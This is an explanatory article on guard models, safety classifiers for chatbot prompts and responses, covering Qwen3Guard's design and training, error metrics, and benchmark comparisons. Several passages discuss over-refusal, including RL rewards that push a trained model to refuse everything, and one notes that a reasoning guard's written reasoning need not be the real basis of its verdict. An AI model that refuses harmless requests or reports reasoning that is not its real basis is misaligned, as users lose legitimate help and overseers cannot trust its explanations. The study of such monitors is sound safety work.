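# Guard models as safety classifiers for language model outputs: accuracy, limits and use in training

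## What guard models are and what they are used for

A guard model, or guard, is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually with a category of harm attached. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day without damaging the liver. The chatbot gives the usual limit of four grams, warns that damage can begin before any symptoms, and advises anyone who has taken more to call a doctor at once. The user might well have a toothache, but someone planning an overdose might have the same exchange.

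The guard's only input is a block of text that contains an instruction to check for unsafe content, a list of harm categories, the conversation, and a description of the verdict's format. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team, returns its verdicts in a fixed format that Qwen published with the models in September 2025. It would return three lines for the chatbot's answer, such as "Safety: Safe", "Categories: None" and "Refusal: No", and two lines for the question alone, such as "Safety: Controversial" and "Categories: Suicide & Self-Harm". These verdicts are invented for illustration. "Controversial" is a middle label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

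What counts as unsafe depends on the safety policy, the written rules that a guard applies. Under the self-harm rule in the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), content is harmful if it encourages self-harm or details methods for it. An answer that gives a dose limit with a warning arguably does neither. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter rule for Meta's guard. Once a user expresses or implies an intent to self-harm, any answer is inappropriate unless it links to health resources. If the user asking about paracetamol had hinted at despair, the chatbot's answer would have broken that rule because it contains no links.

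### Prompts, responses and refusals

Inan and colleagues also separated the task of classifying the user's prompt from that of classifying the model's response. Earlier moderation tools had combined the two, and they believed they were the first to separate them. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, so the prompt is safe but the response falls under criminal planning. In the demonstration that Qwen published, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines, and Qwen3Guard labels the prompt unsafe and the response safe.

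So a harmful prompt is poor evidence of a harmful response, and a system that blocks on the prompt alone will stop some conversations in which the response would have been harmless. Whether that is a fault depends on how much risk one is willing to accept. The Qwen team found that guards and test sets disagree more about prompts than about responses. They guessed that some follow a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets borderline prompts through on the assumption that the reply will be safe, while others follow a "prevent-at-source" approach, which stops them at the prompt.

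A harm label also doesn't show whether the model answered the request. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A correct explanation and a refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a separate refusal label is needed to tell them apart. On a test set of such responses, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score (explained below) of 90.8 for detecting harm but only 64.1 for detecting refusals, lower than the 71.0 scored by a simple list of refusal keywords. The refusal score is low partly because Llama Guard 2 has no refusal label, so Rao and colleagues had to count every response it labelled safe as a refusal, including harmless answers. Their own guard model, WildGuard, which they trained to detect refusals as a separate task, scored 92.8 for detecting them.

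### Judges, reward models and verifiers

Guard models are easy to confuse with three other tools that grade the outputs of language models. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model instructed to grade outputs. It was not trained only to classify safety, so it can also grade other things, such as essays. A reward model, as the term is used here, learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give the preferred answer a higher score. It needs no written rules, and its score may reflect tone or length as much as substance. A verifier for mathematics checks whether the final answer matches a known result. A guard has no known result to compare against, so its verdict is a weaker check.

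One experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* used a guard model alongside a reward model, an LLM judge and problems with known answers. The Qwen team trained a small chatbot to be safer, using Qwen3Guard for the safety part of the reward and WorldPM-Helpsteer2 to score helpfulness. A much larger Qwen model then judged the result. The team also tested the chatbot on contest mathematics problems to see whether it had lost ability during training.

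These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes any safety policy a developer writes and reasons about it before giving a verdict, much like a judge model, though OpenAI trained it for classification. Granite Guardian 4.1, IBM's guard model of April 2026, can also pick the best of several responses, which is usually a reward model's task. Ollama (2026), a service for running open models, lists it ahead of reward models many times its size on one test of this task.

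Guards exist as a separate tool in large part because of cost. A filter has to run on every message, and a small model is cheap to run. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guards at between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That range is about right for typical guards, but Qwen3Guard starts at 0.6 billion and gpt-oss-safeguard goes up to 120 billion. Companies also weigh the alternatives. For example, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), written for the software vendor Red Hat, contrasts the flexibility of LLM judges with the reliability and portability of traditional guardrails.

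### Misses and false alarms

A guard can be wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, is harmful content that the guard labels safe. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless content that it labels unsafe. Take 1,000 invented responses, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Guard labels unsafe | Guard labels safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 30 (false alarms) | 870 | 900 |
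| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80/110, or 72.7%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, here 80/100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 76.2%. Researchers prefer F1 to accuracy because harmful items are usually rare. This guard has an accuracy of 95%, but a guard that labelled every response safe would have an accuracy of 90% and a recall of zero.

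F1 also has a drawback, because it can give nearly the same score to guards that make quite different errors. A guard that caught 90 of the 100 harmful responses and raised 46 false alarms would score 76.3%, almost the same as the guard in the table, with half the misses and about 50% more false alarms. It therefore helps to report the two kinds of error separately, as *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does. On its test prompts, Llama Guard 3 labelled 96.1% of the harmful ones correctly but only 57.1% of the harmless ones. WildGuard labelled 89.1% of the harmful prompts and 91.7% of the harmless ones correctly.

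A guard's false-alarm rate evidently depends on the test material as well as the guard. Llama Guard 3 can raise more false alarms than WildGuard, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the reverse on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Llama Guard 3 was right 94.8% of the time and WildGuard 77.0%.

### Filter, evaluator and source of reward

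The oldest use of guards is filtering deployed systems. In the simplest setup, the guard checks the prompt, the response or both, and the system shows a stock refusal if the guard finds something unsafe. Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard, used this way, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts engineered to get a model past its safety training) from 79.8% to 2.4%. If the guard misses something, a user sees harmful text, and if it raises a false alarm, the system refuses a harmless request, which is known as over-refusal. Most requests are harmless, so there are many chances for false alarms. Huang and colleagues attribute much over-refusal to guards that are more cautious than the chatbot's developers intended. They propose that the guard attach its warning to the prompt and let the chatbot answer anyway, which they found adds 2 to 10% to the response time at realistic rates of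 harmful input.

Which error is worse also depends on what happens after the filter. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a layered system for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews it. A false alarm in the fast layer uses some extra computing time, but the reviewer can still clear the message, whereas content that the fast layer misses never reaches the reviewer. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches.

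As an evaluator, a guard reads a model's responses to a set of test prompts, and the share it flags becomes the model's safety score. Individual errors matter less here than the balance between misses and false alarms, because the two offset each other in the score. In the table above, the guard flags 110 responses where 100 are harmful, so the reported harm rate would be 11%, close to the true rate of 10%. The more serious problem for an evaluator is a guard that misses more harmful responses from one model than from another. If a second model also gave 100 harmful responses in 1,000, but phrased them so that the guard missed 50 instead of 20, its reported rate would be 8% with the same 30 false alarms. It would look safer than the first model despite being equally harmful.

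The third use of a guard is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model being updated (the trained model, from here on) writes several responses to the same prompt, and a guard or some other grader scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this over thousands of prompts. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the adjustment for each response depends on how far its score is above or below the average for its group. If the trained model writes eight answers to the paracetamol question, and the guard gives 1 to the six it labels safe and 0 to the other two, the average is 0.75. The algorithm then weights each of the six by +0.25 and each of the other two by −0.75.

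If one of those six answers was harmful, it still gets the same +0.25 as the others. That makes the trained model more likely to write such responses again, whereas a miss in a filter only lets one bad response through. False alarms also do damage, because they penalise useful answers on delicate subjects, and the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to refuse. Even an accurate guard creates some pressure to refuse if the reward measures only safety, and the Qwen team warned that a model trained this way may learn to refuse everything.

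### From Llama Guard to the guards of 2026

Before guard models, developers screened chatbots with tools made for moderating online comments, such as the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. Inan and colleagues objected that these tools enforced one fixed safety policy and used small models, and that outsiders could not retrain them. Their alternative was Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. They made it by further training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an ordinary language model, on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The list of harm categories was part of the input, so a user could swap in a different list without retraining. Most later guards have kept this design.

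The Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard in June 2024, along with 92,000 labelled examples that included jailbreaks and refusals. A month later Google released ShieldGemma, a guard model built on Gemma 2 to detect four types of harm. *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports better results than WildGuard. In a later comparison by the Qwen team on seven sets of English prompts, WildGuard had an average F1 of 85.8, against 70.4 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma. The two comparisons used different metrics and test sets, so neither refutes the other, but Google was evaluating its own model.

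Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, has a middle label between safe and unsafe, covers 119 languages and dialects, and includes a variant that checks a response while the chatbot is still writing it. In October, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which is meant to work from whatever safety policy the developer supplies. Llama Guard could already take new categories as input, but Meta had trained it on one set. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. In March 2026, OpenAI began publishing ready-made safety policies in the form of prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

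Most guards released in 2026 take the same approach. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, dated 4 June by OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), has a standard list of categories and a mode for the developer's own rules. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, of 4 August, presents a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images. The guard's safety policy is written as a yes-or-no question, and its output is the probability of "yes".

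Newer guard models have not been much more accurate than older ones, at least on the usual tests. *Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, introduces LLaDA-Guard, which has an overall F1 of 84.91. WildGuard, by then more than two years old, scores 84.83 in the same comparison. IBM's Granite Guardian fell from 0.81 to 0.79 on Ollama's aggregate safety figure between versions 3.3 and 4.1, though it got much better at checking whether a response follows instructions.

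Older guards therefore remain in use. The distillation recipe of August 2026 uses Llama Guard 3 as the teacher for a smaller classifier. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models from the same month, includes gpt-oss-safeguard alongside YuFeng-XGuard, a newer guard from Alibaba. In October, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested whether Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard could spot prompt injections in written opinions. Prompt injections are instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that reads it.

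## How Qwen3Guard reaches a verdict

Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. The generative version takes a complete prompt or response and writes its verdict as text, while the streaming version labels a response piece by piece as the chatbot produces it. The Qwen team recommends the generative version for labelling datasets and supplying rewards in reinforcement learning, and the streaming version for live moderation. Both are built on Qwen3, the team's general-purpose language model, and come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

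### The instruction and the verdict

A developer using the generative version passes it only the conversation, which the software that comes with the model inserts into a fixed instruction. The instruction begins with the task, which is to assess either the user's last message or the assistant's last response. Next come a short safety policy defining Safe, Unsafe and Controversial, the category names, the conversation and the answer format. When the model is assessing a response, the instruction also defines a refusal as a reply that declines the request or doesn't comply with it.

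Qwen3Guard writes the severity first, then the category and, for responses, the refusal line. Because a language model writes from left to right, the category can't influence the severity that precedes it.

Qwen's model card lists nine categories: violent content, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personally identifiable information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation, and jailbreak attempts. The last applies only to prompts. "Unethical acts" is very broad and includes hate speech, insults, stereotypes and defamation. "Politically sensitive topics" covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about governments, history or public figures, which is narrower than the name suggests. The model card defines the categories but the instruction only names them, so the guard learned the limits of each category in training. A developer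 could edit the list, but the Qwen team built in no mechanism for adapting the guard to a different safety policy.

The program that calls the guard still has to extract the label from its text output. Qwen's sample code searches for the word "Safety:" followed by one of the three labels and returns nothing if it finds no match, so the developer has to decide how to handle that case. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the guard, documented in *Qwen3Guard*, treats an unreadable verdict as a failed check. It also converts the labels into risk scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. These scores carry no more information than the labels, although they look like probabilities.

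Qwen3Guard answers "Yes" too often on the refusal line. On WildGuard's test set, the 4-billion-parameter guard found 98.4% of the refusals, but about one in six of the responses it labelled as refusals weren't (83.3% precision). Its F1 score of 90.2 was still slightly higher than WildGuard's 88.6.

### What the guard learned from

The Qwen team trained the guard on more than 1.19 million labelled examples, about 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. Chinese makes up 27% of the data and English 22%.

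To produce the prompts, the team divided its safety policy into fine-grained topics, collected a few prompts for each, and had language models write more like them. They sometimes required a particular keyword, such as the name of an explosive, to make the prompts more varied. They also wrote safe and unsafe prompts in pairs with similar wording, so that the guard wouldn't learn to react to irrelevant words. Their example pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", which teaches the guard that "make" is harmless. The pair doesn't teach it that a prompt containing "bomb" can be safe, which would require harmless training prompts about bombs, such as a question about how wartime bomb disposal worked.

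Harmful responses were harder to get, because chat models with safety training rarely write them. The team generated them with base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which have learned to continue text but not to refuse. This produced enough examples, but Qwen3Guard may have learned to associate the Unsafe label with the way base models write. A jailbroken chatbot might give the same dangerous information in tidier prose, with headings and a warning at the end.

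The Qwen team also collected reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before they answer, from its own models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1's smaller derivatives. They are long and informal, and may discuss a harmful method that the model then leaves out of its answer. On a hand-labelled test set that includes such traces, the 4-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 84.0, against 81.1 for PolyGuard, an earlier multilingual guard, and 71.4 for WildGuard. The team wrote that its guard "significantly outperforms all previous guard models" here, but the lead over PolyGuard was only 2.9 points.

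The team translated the examples into 15 more languages with its own translation system, Qwen-MT. The guard supports 119 languages and dialects, so for most of them it must rely on what Qwen3 had already learned. The smallest guard does much worse than the largest outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the largest guard's F1 falls from 92.1 in English to an average of 83.9 over 30 less widely tested languages, while the smallest guard's falls from 90.2 to 72.2. The team checked the translations with software, an LLM judge and some manual review. An accurate translation can still carry the wrong label, because the same remark may be a mild joke in one country and a serious insult in another. The team also warned that the guard may not reflect local laws and norms.

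### Labels from one family of models

People labelled some of the examples. Several Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B, labelled the rest by vote, with a small human-labelled set as a reference. The severity labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. That is good agreement, but a dataset of this size could still contain many wrong labels. If precision and recall were both 0.9, one in ten harmful examples would be labelled Safe, and one in ten Unsafe labels would be wrong.

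Voting removes errors only if the models make different ones. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of items. If their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of items. If they all mislabel the same items, the vote will be wrong on 10%, as often as a single model. Qwen models share much of their training, so the error rate of their vote is probably between these two figures.

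Qwen models were also used at almost every other stage of Qwen3Guard's development. They provided its starting parameters, harmful responses for training and the translations, and another Qwen model later corrected the labels. Qwen3Guard has therefore largely learned to judge harm as other Qwen models do, with a small amount of correction from human judgement. This makes agreement from another Qwen model weaker evidence for a verdict than agreement from an unrelated model. Human labels are the only real check on errors that Qwen models share, and the validation set can reveal only the shared errors that its human-labelled examples cover.

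### How the Controversial label is made

Because the middle label is ambiguous, neither the human-labelled nor the synthetic data contained many examples of it. The Qwen team created more by varying the ratio of Safe to Unsafe examples in training. A model trained on two Safe examples for every Unsafe one was more permissive than a model trained on equal numbers, and it labelled some borderline items Safe instead of Unsafe.

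In an idealised classifier, changing the training mix from equal numbers of Safe and Unsafe examples multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by the new ratio of Unsafe to Safe examples. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers gives a response a 60% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Training on twice as many Safe examples would halve the odds to 0.75, or 43%, and change the verdict to Safe, while training on twice as many Unsafe examples would double them to 3, or 75%. Two models trained with those opposite ratios would disagree about every item to which the balanced model gives a probability between one third and two thirds. Real networks follow this rule only roughly, and the team tuned its ratios on a validation set.

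The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training data evenly into parts A and B.
2. Train two models on part A with different mixes of Safe and Unsafe examples, so that one is strict and the other loose.
3. Have both models label part B. Where they agree, keep their verdict, and where they disagree, mark the item Controversial.
4. Swap the two parts and repeat, so that every item gets a new label.

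The split is there because a model tends to repeat the labels it was trained on. A model trained on part A has never seen the labels in part B and has to judge those items afresh. (The strict and loose models in this procedure are separate from strict mode and loose mode, which are two ways of counting the finished guard's verdicts.)

The Qwen3Guard technical report is inconsistent about how the strict and loose models were trained. The Qwen team writes that more Safe examples make a model more permissive. Yet they describe the strict model, which they say tends to predict Unsafe, as the one trained with extra Safe examples, and the loose model as the one trained with extra Unsafe examples. The most likely explanation is that they swapped the two descriptions, since their own preliminary experiment supports the opposite pairing. Reproducing the method would presumably mean giving the strict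 model more Unsafe examples. The error shouldn't affect the labels, because the two models disagree about the same items whichever one is called strict.

The procedure does affect what the "controversial" label means. Officially, the label marks content whose harmfulness depends on context. In the training data, it mostly marks content on which two models from the same family, trained on different mixes of examples, gave different answers. These will often be the same items, but not always. Both models might give the same verdict on a political joke that divides readers in two countries, and they might disagree about a clumsy translation that nobody would find controversial. A developer can therefore choose between two thresholds by counting the label as unsafe or as safe, but can't specify which contexts matter.

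### Cleaning the labels

The team then went over the labels again, in a step they call label distillation. They split the data into two new halves, trained models on one half and used them to correct the labels in the other, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Distillation usually means training a small model to imitate a larger one, but here it means using the larger model to produce cleaner labels.

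For the 4-billion-parameter guard, this raised the average F1 on prompts by 0.47 points in strict mode and 1.10 in loose mode, and on responses by 0.50 and 0.76. These gains are small, and the strict-mode gain on prompts comes entirely from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts that is one of the seven test sets. The guard gained 3.3 points on ToxicChat, while its changes on the other six add up to zero. The other three gains each come from several test sets, so the method probably helps a little.

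This kind of cleaning works best on scattered mistakes. If an example in one half has the wrong label but similar examples in the other half have the right one, a model trained on the other half will tend to correct it. But if the original voters labelled a certain kind of harmful response Safe throughout the dataset, both halves will contain the same mistake, so a model trained on either half will confirm the wrong labels in the other.

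### Judging a response while it appears

The generative version can judge a response only once it has the text, and by then a user who watches the words appear may have read them. The streaming version avoids the wait by not writing a verdict at all. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and after each token the model's final layer holds a long list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. The Qwen team added small classifiers, called classification heads, that turn this list into probabilities:

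x = LayerNorm(W₁h), and then severity = softmax(W₂x)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights learned in training. LayerNorm puts the numbers on a common scale, and softmax turns them into probabilities for Safe, Controversial and Unsafe that add up to 1. A parallel calculation gives the category. The guard uses separate heads for prompts and responses. It classifies a prompt once, after the last token, and a response at every token.

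Training such a guard requires a label for each token, but the dataset had only one per response. To find the point where a harmful response turns harmful, the team cut the response off after each token and had several language models complete it. The generative Qwen3Guard then classified the completions. If it classified at least 85% of them as unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate for that point. In pilot experiments, this threshold had agreed well with human labels.

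On its own, this test can place the turning point too early. An innocent opening like "Here are some methods" may lead to harmful completions because the models tend to continue that way. The team therefore asked Qwen3-235B-A22B to judge the cut-off text without guessing what came next. The first token that failed both tests became the boundary. Every token before it counts as safe, and every token from there on gets the label of the whole response, even if the last sentence is harmless advice about ventilation. This works for a system that stops at the first flagged token, but the later labels don't reliably show which sentences were harmful.

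In its evaluation, the team raised an alarm only when the guard labelled two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. If the guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, at random, a harmless response of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of setting off an alarm without this rule and about a 0.1% chance with it. The real benefit must be smaller, because neighbouring tokens have almost the same context, so an error on one makes an error on the next more likely.

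Mozilla.ai's wrapper, as described in *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, does not apply this rule. It takes the worst severity of any token, so a single stray token is enough to fail a response. By default, even a Controversial token is enough. The wrapper also runs on finished responses, which gives up the main advantage of streaming. Its users will probably see more false alarms than the team's published results suggest.

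To measure how early the guard raises an alarm, the team asked people to mark the first harmful sentence in each response. In 813 responses without reasoning traces, the guard's first alarm fell in the marked sentence nearly 86% of the time. In 569 responses with reasoning traces, it detected the harmful content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Because 128 tokens is roughly a hundred English words, a user could still have read a paragraph of harmful text if the system showed it immediately. The team dropped examples with inconsistent human labels, which probably made the test easier.

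Streaming costs some accuracy. The table gives the team's average F1 scores for the generative version, followed by the streaming version, with the better of strict and loose mode on each test set:

| Test material | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 88.1 / 86.3 | 89.3 / 89.1 | 90.0 / 88.3 |
| English responses | 82.0 / 79.2 | 83.7 / 81.8 | 83.9 / 81.1 |
| Chinese prompts | 80.8 / 80.5 | 84.6 / 84.1 | 85.1 / 84.4 |
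| Chinese responses | 84.9 / 81.9 | 87.3 / 84.9 | 87.1 / 85.0 |
| Multilingual prompts | 74.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 80.2 | 85.0 / 82.7 |
| Multilingual responses | 74.2 / 70.6 | 78.1 / 75.5 | 77.6 / 75.8 |

The team puts the average loss at around two points. That is about right overall, but the smallest guard loses more than ten points on multilingual prompts. In English and Chinese, the loss is larger for responses than for prompts. This makes sense because the streaming version sees the whole prompt before judging it but must judge responses before they are finished.

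The streaming version takes much less computation to moderate a response during generation because it reads each token only once. The generative version could check a response every 32 tokens, but it would have to reread everything each time. For a 1,024-token response, it would make 32 checks and read 16,896 tokens, over 16 times the length of the response, not counting the instruction and the prompt.

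The streaming guard depends on Qwen3's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The guard takes these numbers as input. For a chatbot with a different tokenizer, Qwen tells developers to convert the text into Qwen3's tokens first and feed them in gradually. In a live stream, the software has to hold some text back, because the next letters to arrive may change which token the last few belong to. The generative version avoids this problem because it takes ordinary text.

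An early alarm also lets a system revise a response instead of just stopping it. The Qwen team combined the streaming guard with CARE, a method that holds back the latest 40 tokens, deletes them if the guard flags a problem, and has the chatbot try again up to five times. On a set of jailbreak prompts, this raised a small Qwen chatbot's share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7% as graded by a large Qwen model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% as graded by WildGuard. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

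### Guards that reason first

Neither version of Qwen3Guard explains its verdict or works through the case beforehand. Other developers have trained guards to write out their reasoning before giving a label. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to do this with about 10,000 public examples, less than 1% of the number the Qwen team used. The prompt for the resulting guard, also called RSafe, lists harm categories and tells it to reason step by step before answering "safe" or "unsafe".

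They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which each verdict earned a reward of

α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy

where format is 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the required form, and accuracy is 1 if the form is correct and the answer also matches the label. The reward takes no account of whether the reasoning is any good, so a poor argument that happens to end in the right label earns as much as a sound one. Zheng and colleagues claim "full transparency" for their guard, which seems too strong. A developer can read the reasoning and may well find it useful, but nothing in the training ensures that it is the real basis for the verdict.

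Reasoning does seem to improve RSafe's accuracy. It raised the guard's F1 on five of six test sets. On XSTest, a set of responses to prompts that often only sound dangerous, F1 rose from 47.4 to 81.6, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of responses, it rose from 84.6 to 92.1. On OpenAI's moderation data, it fell from 78.0 to 76.4. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard don't reason, but both scored higher than RSafe on XSTest, at about 93.

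These scores don't show whether RSafe is better than Qwen3Guard. WildGuard has an F1 of 92.6 on PKU-SafeRLHF in Zheng and colleagues' comparison but 64.2 in the Qwen team's, so the two groups must have set up the test differently.

RSafe's clearer advantage is that a developer can change its categories without retraining, because it reasons about whatever categories are in its instruction. Zheng and colleagues tested this on WildGuard's test set, which they had left out of the training data. With its usual categories, RSafe had an F1 of 77.2, the same as Llama Guard, although it did better on the jailbreak prompts and worse on the ordinary ones. When they gave it the test set's own categories, its F1 rose to 82.3. Comparing that score with Llama Guard's is a little unfair, because Llama Guard didn't get the new categories, but RSafe still improved on its own earlier score. The improvement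 depends on the developer knowing which categories to ask for, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

A guard that reasons before giving its verdict is slower, and one that writes a paragraph for each check can't keep up with a chatbot token by token. A newer guard tries to limit this delay. According to its model card, *SingGuard 8b*, its first token gives a quick safety signal, and it goes on to reason only when a case needs a more precise judgement.

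## Whose definition of "unsafe" a guard applies

Whether a guard's label is correct depends on the safety policy it is checked against. A battle scene from a war novel falls within Qwen3Guard's category for violent content, which includes depictions of violence as well as instructions for committing it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that would treat the same scene as safe, because its violence category covers only targeted expressions of hate, violence or discrimination. However accurate a guard is, its label for the scene can't be correct under both policies.

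What counts as unsafe also depends on place and purpose. Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but unremarkable elsewhere, and that a journalist may need descriptions of violence or drug use that a general chatbot would restrict. Some rules apply only to a single product. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions a video-game forum that needs to catch posts about cheating in the game, which fit none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories.

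Safety policies differ mainly over borderline material, and most of the guards tested recognise plainly dangerous prompts. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of such prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 99.5 in strict mode and 97.4 in loose mode, and five of the seven rival guards that the Qwen team tested score 98 or more. On borderline material, F1 counts a mismatch between a guard's label and the test set's label as an error, whether the guard misjudged the text or the people who labelled the test set followed different rules.

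### One guard on two test sets

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, Controversial, which a developer counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The guard gives the same verdicts in both modes, so comparing their scores shows the effect of different rules for what counts as unsafe. On Aegis, a set of prompts from NVIDIA, the 8-billion-parameter guard has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, strict mode has the lower F1, at 68.8 compared with 81.3 in loose mode.

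To see how this happens, suppose a test set has 40 clearly harmful prompts, 20 borderline ones and 40 harmless ones, and a guard sorts them perfectly into Unsafe, Controversial and Safe. If the people who labelled the set counted the borderline prompts as harmful, strict mode gets an F1 of 100, while loose mode finds only 40 of the 60 harmful prompts and gets 80. If they counted the borderline prompts as harmless, loose mode gets 100, while strict mode gets 80 because 20 of its 60 flags are false alarms. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also attributes the real reversal to labelling, which is stricter in Aegis than in OpenAI's set.

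Guards with only two labels show the same split, but a developer can't switch them from one side to the other so easily. WildGuard scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on OpenAI's set, while the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scores 70.3 and 82.1. WildGuard leads by 19 points on the first set and trails by 10 on the second, so which guard is more accurate depends on whose rules are applied. The Qwen team calls WildGuard overly conservative on OpenAI's set. That is fair by OpenAI's standard, but ShieldGemma could equally be called lax by the standard of Aegis.

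The two sets also contain different prompts, so topic or style may explain some of the difference between them. Topic and style can't explain what happens when a developer switches modes, because the prompts and verdicts stay the same.

### Choosing the mode after seeing the answers

The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts for its largest guard, the highest in its comparison. According to a note under its results, the team used the score from the better of the guard's two modes on each test set. The table gives the underlying scores. The fixed-mode averages in the last row are calculated from the team's figures.

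| Test set | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | PolyGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 | 72.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 80.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| WildGuard's test set | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
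| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 85.8 |

If a developer has to use a single mode throughout, Qwen3Guard goes from leading PolyGuard by three points to trailing it by less than one, and its lead over WildGuard shrinks to about half a point.

The figure of 90.0 does estimate how well the guard would perform if a developer who knows their own rules labelled a small sample and picked the mode that fits. But the Qwen team used the test answers to choose the mode, and gave the rival guards no choice. A two-label guard also assigns a probability to the word "unsafe", so its developer could set a second, more lenient threshold. That would presumably have raised WildGuard's score on OpenAI's set in much the same way.

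One of the team's own experiments gives some evidence for this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter guard without the Controversial label, and its scores on the seven sets average 85.8. The matching guard with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 with the better mode for each set (again calculated from the team's figures). On these prompts, then, the label added nothing when the mode was fixed, and the whole gain of 3.6 points comes from choosing the better mode for each set.

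Qwen3Guard still leads on responses. Its largest model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, against 79.9 for WildGuard, the best rival. Choosing the better mode for each test set adds only 0.3 points to the strict average, which fits the team's observation that test sets differ less in how they label responses than in how they label prompts.

The two modes nearly tie on English prompts because large gains and losses cancel out, which can mislead a developer. On the Arabic part of RTP-LX's toxic prompts, the largest guard's F1 falls from 88.4 in strict mode to 43.5 in loose mode. A developer who chose loose mode for its strong results on ToxicChat would miss much of the Arabic abuse that strict mode catches.

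Other developers have adopted the same scoring. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, retested several guards for a chip company that also trains its own. Their average for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on English prompts was 89.9, close to the Qwen team's 89.3. This confirms the measurement but is weak evidence for Qwen3Guard's lead, because they also took the better mode on each test set. The company's own guards also have a Controversial label, but Llama Guard 4, in the same comparison, answers only safe or unsafe and so has only one score per set.

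### The political test set

Qwen3Guard has its widest lead on a test set that the Qwen team built. The set has 1,412 Chinese prompts on politically sensitive topics, 862 of which the team counts as harmful. The largest Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 on the set in strict mode. The seven rival guards score between 5.7 (NVIDIA's NemoGuard) and 48.3 (PolyGuard).

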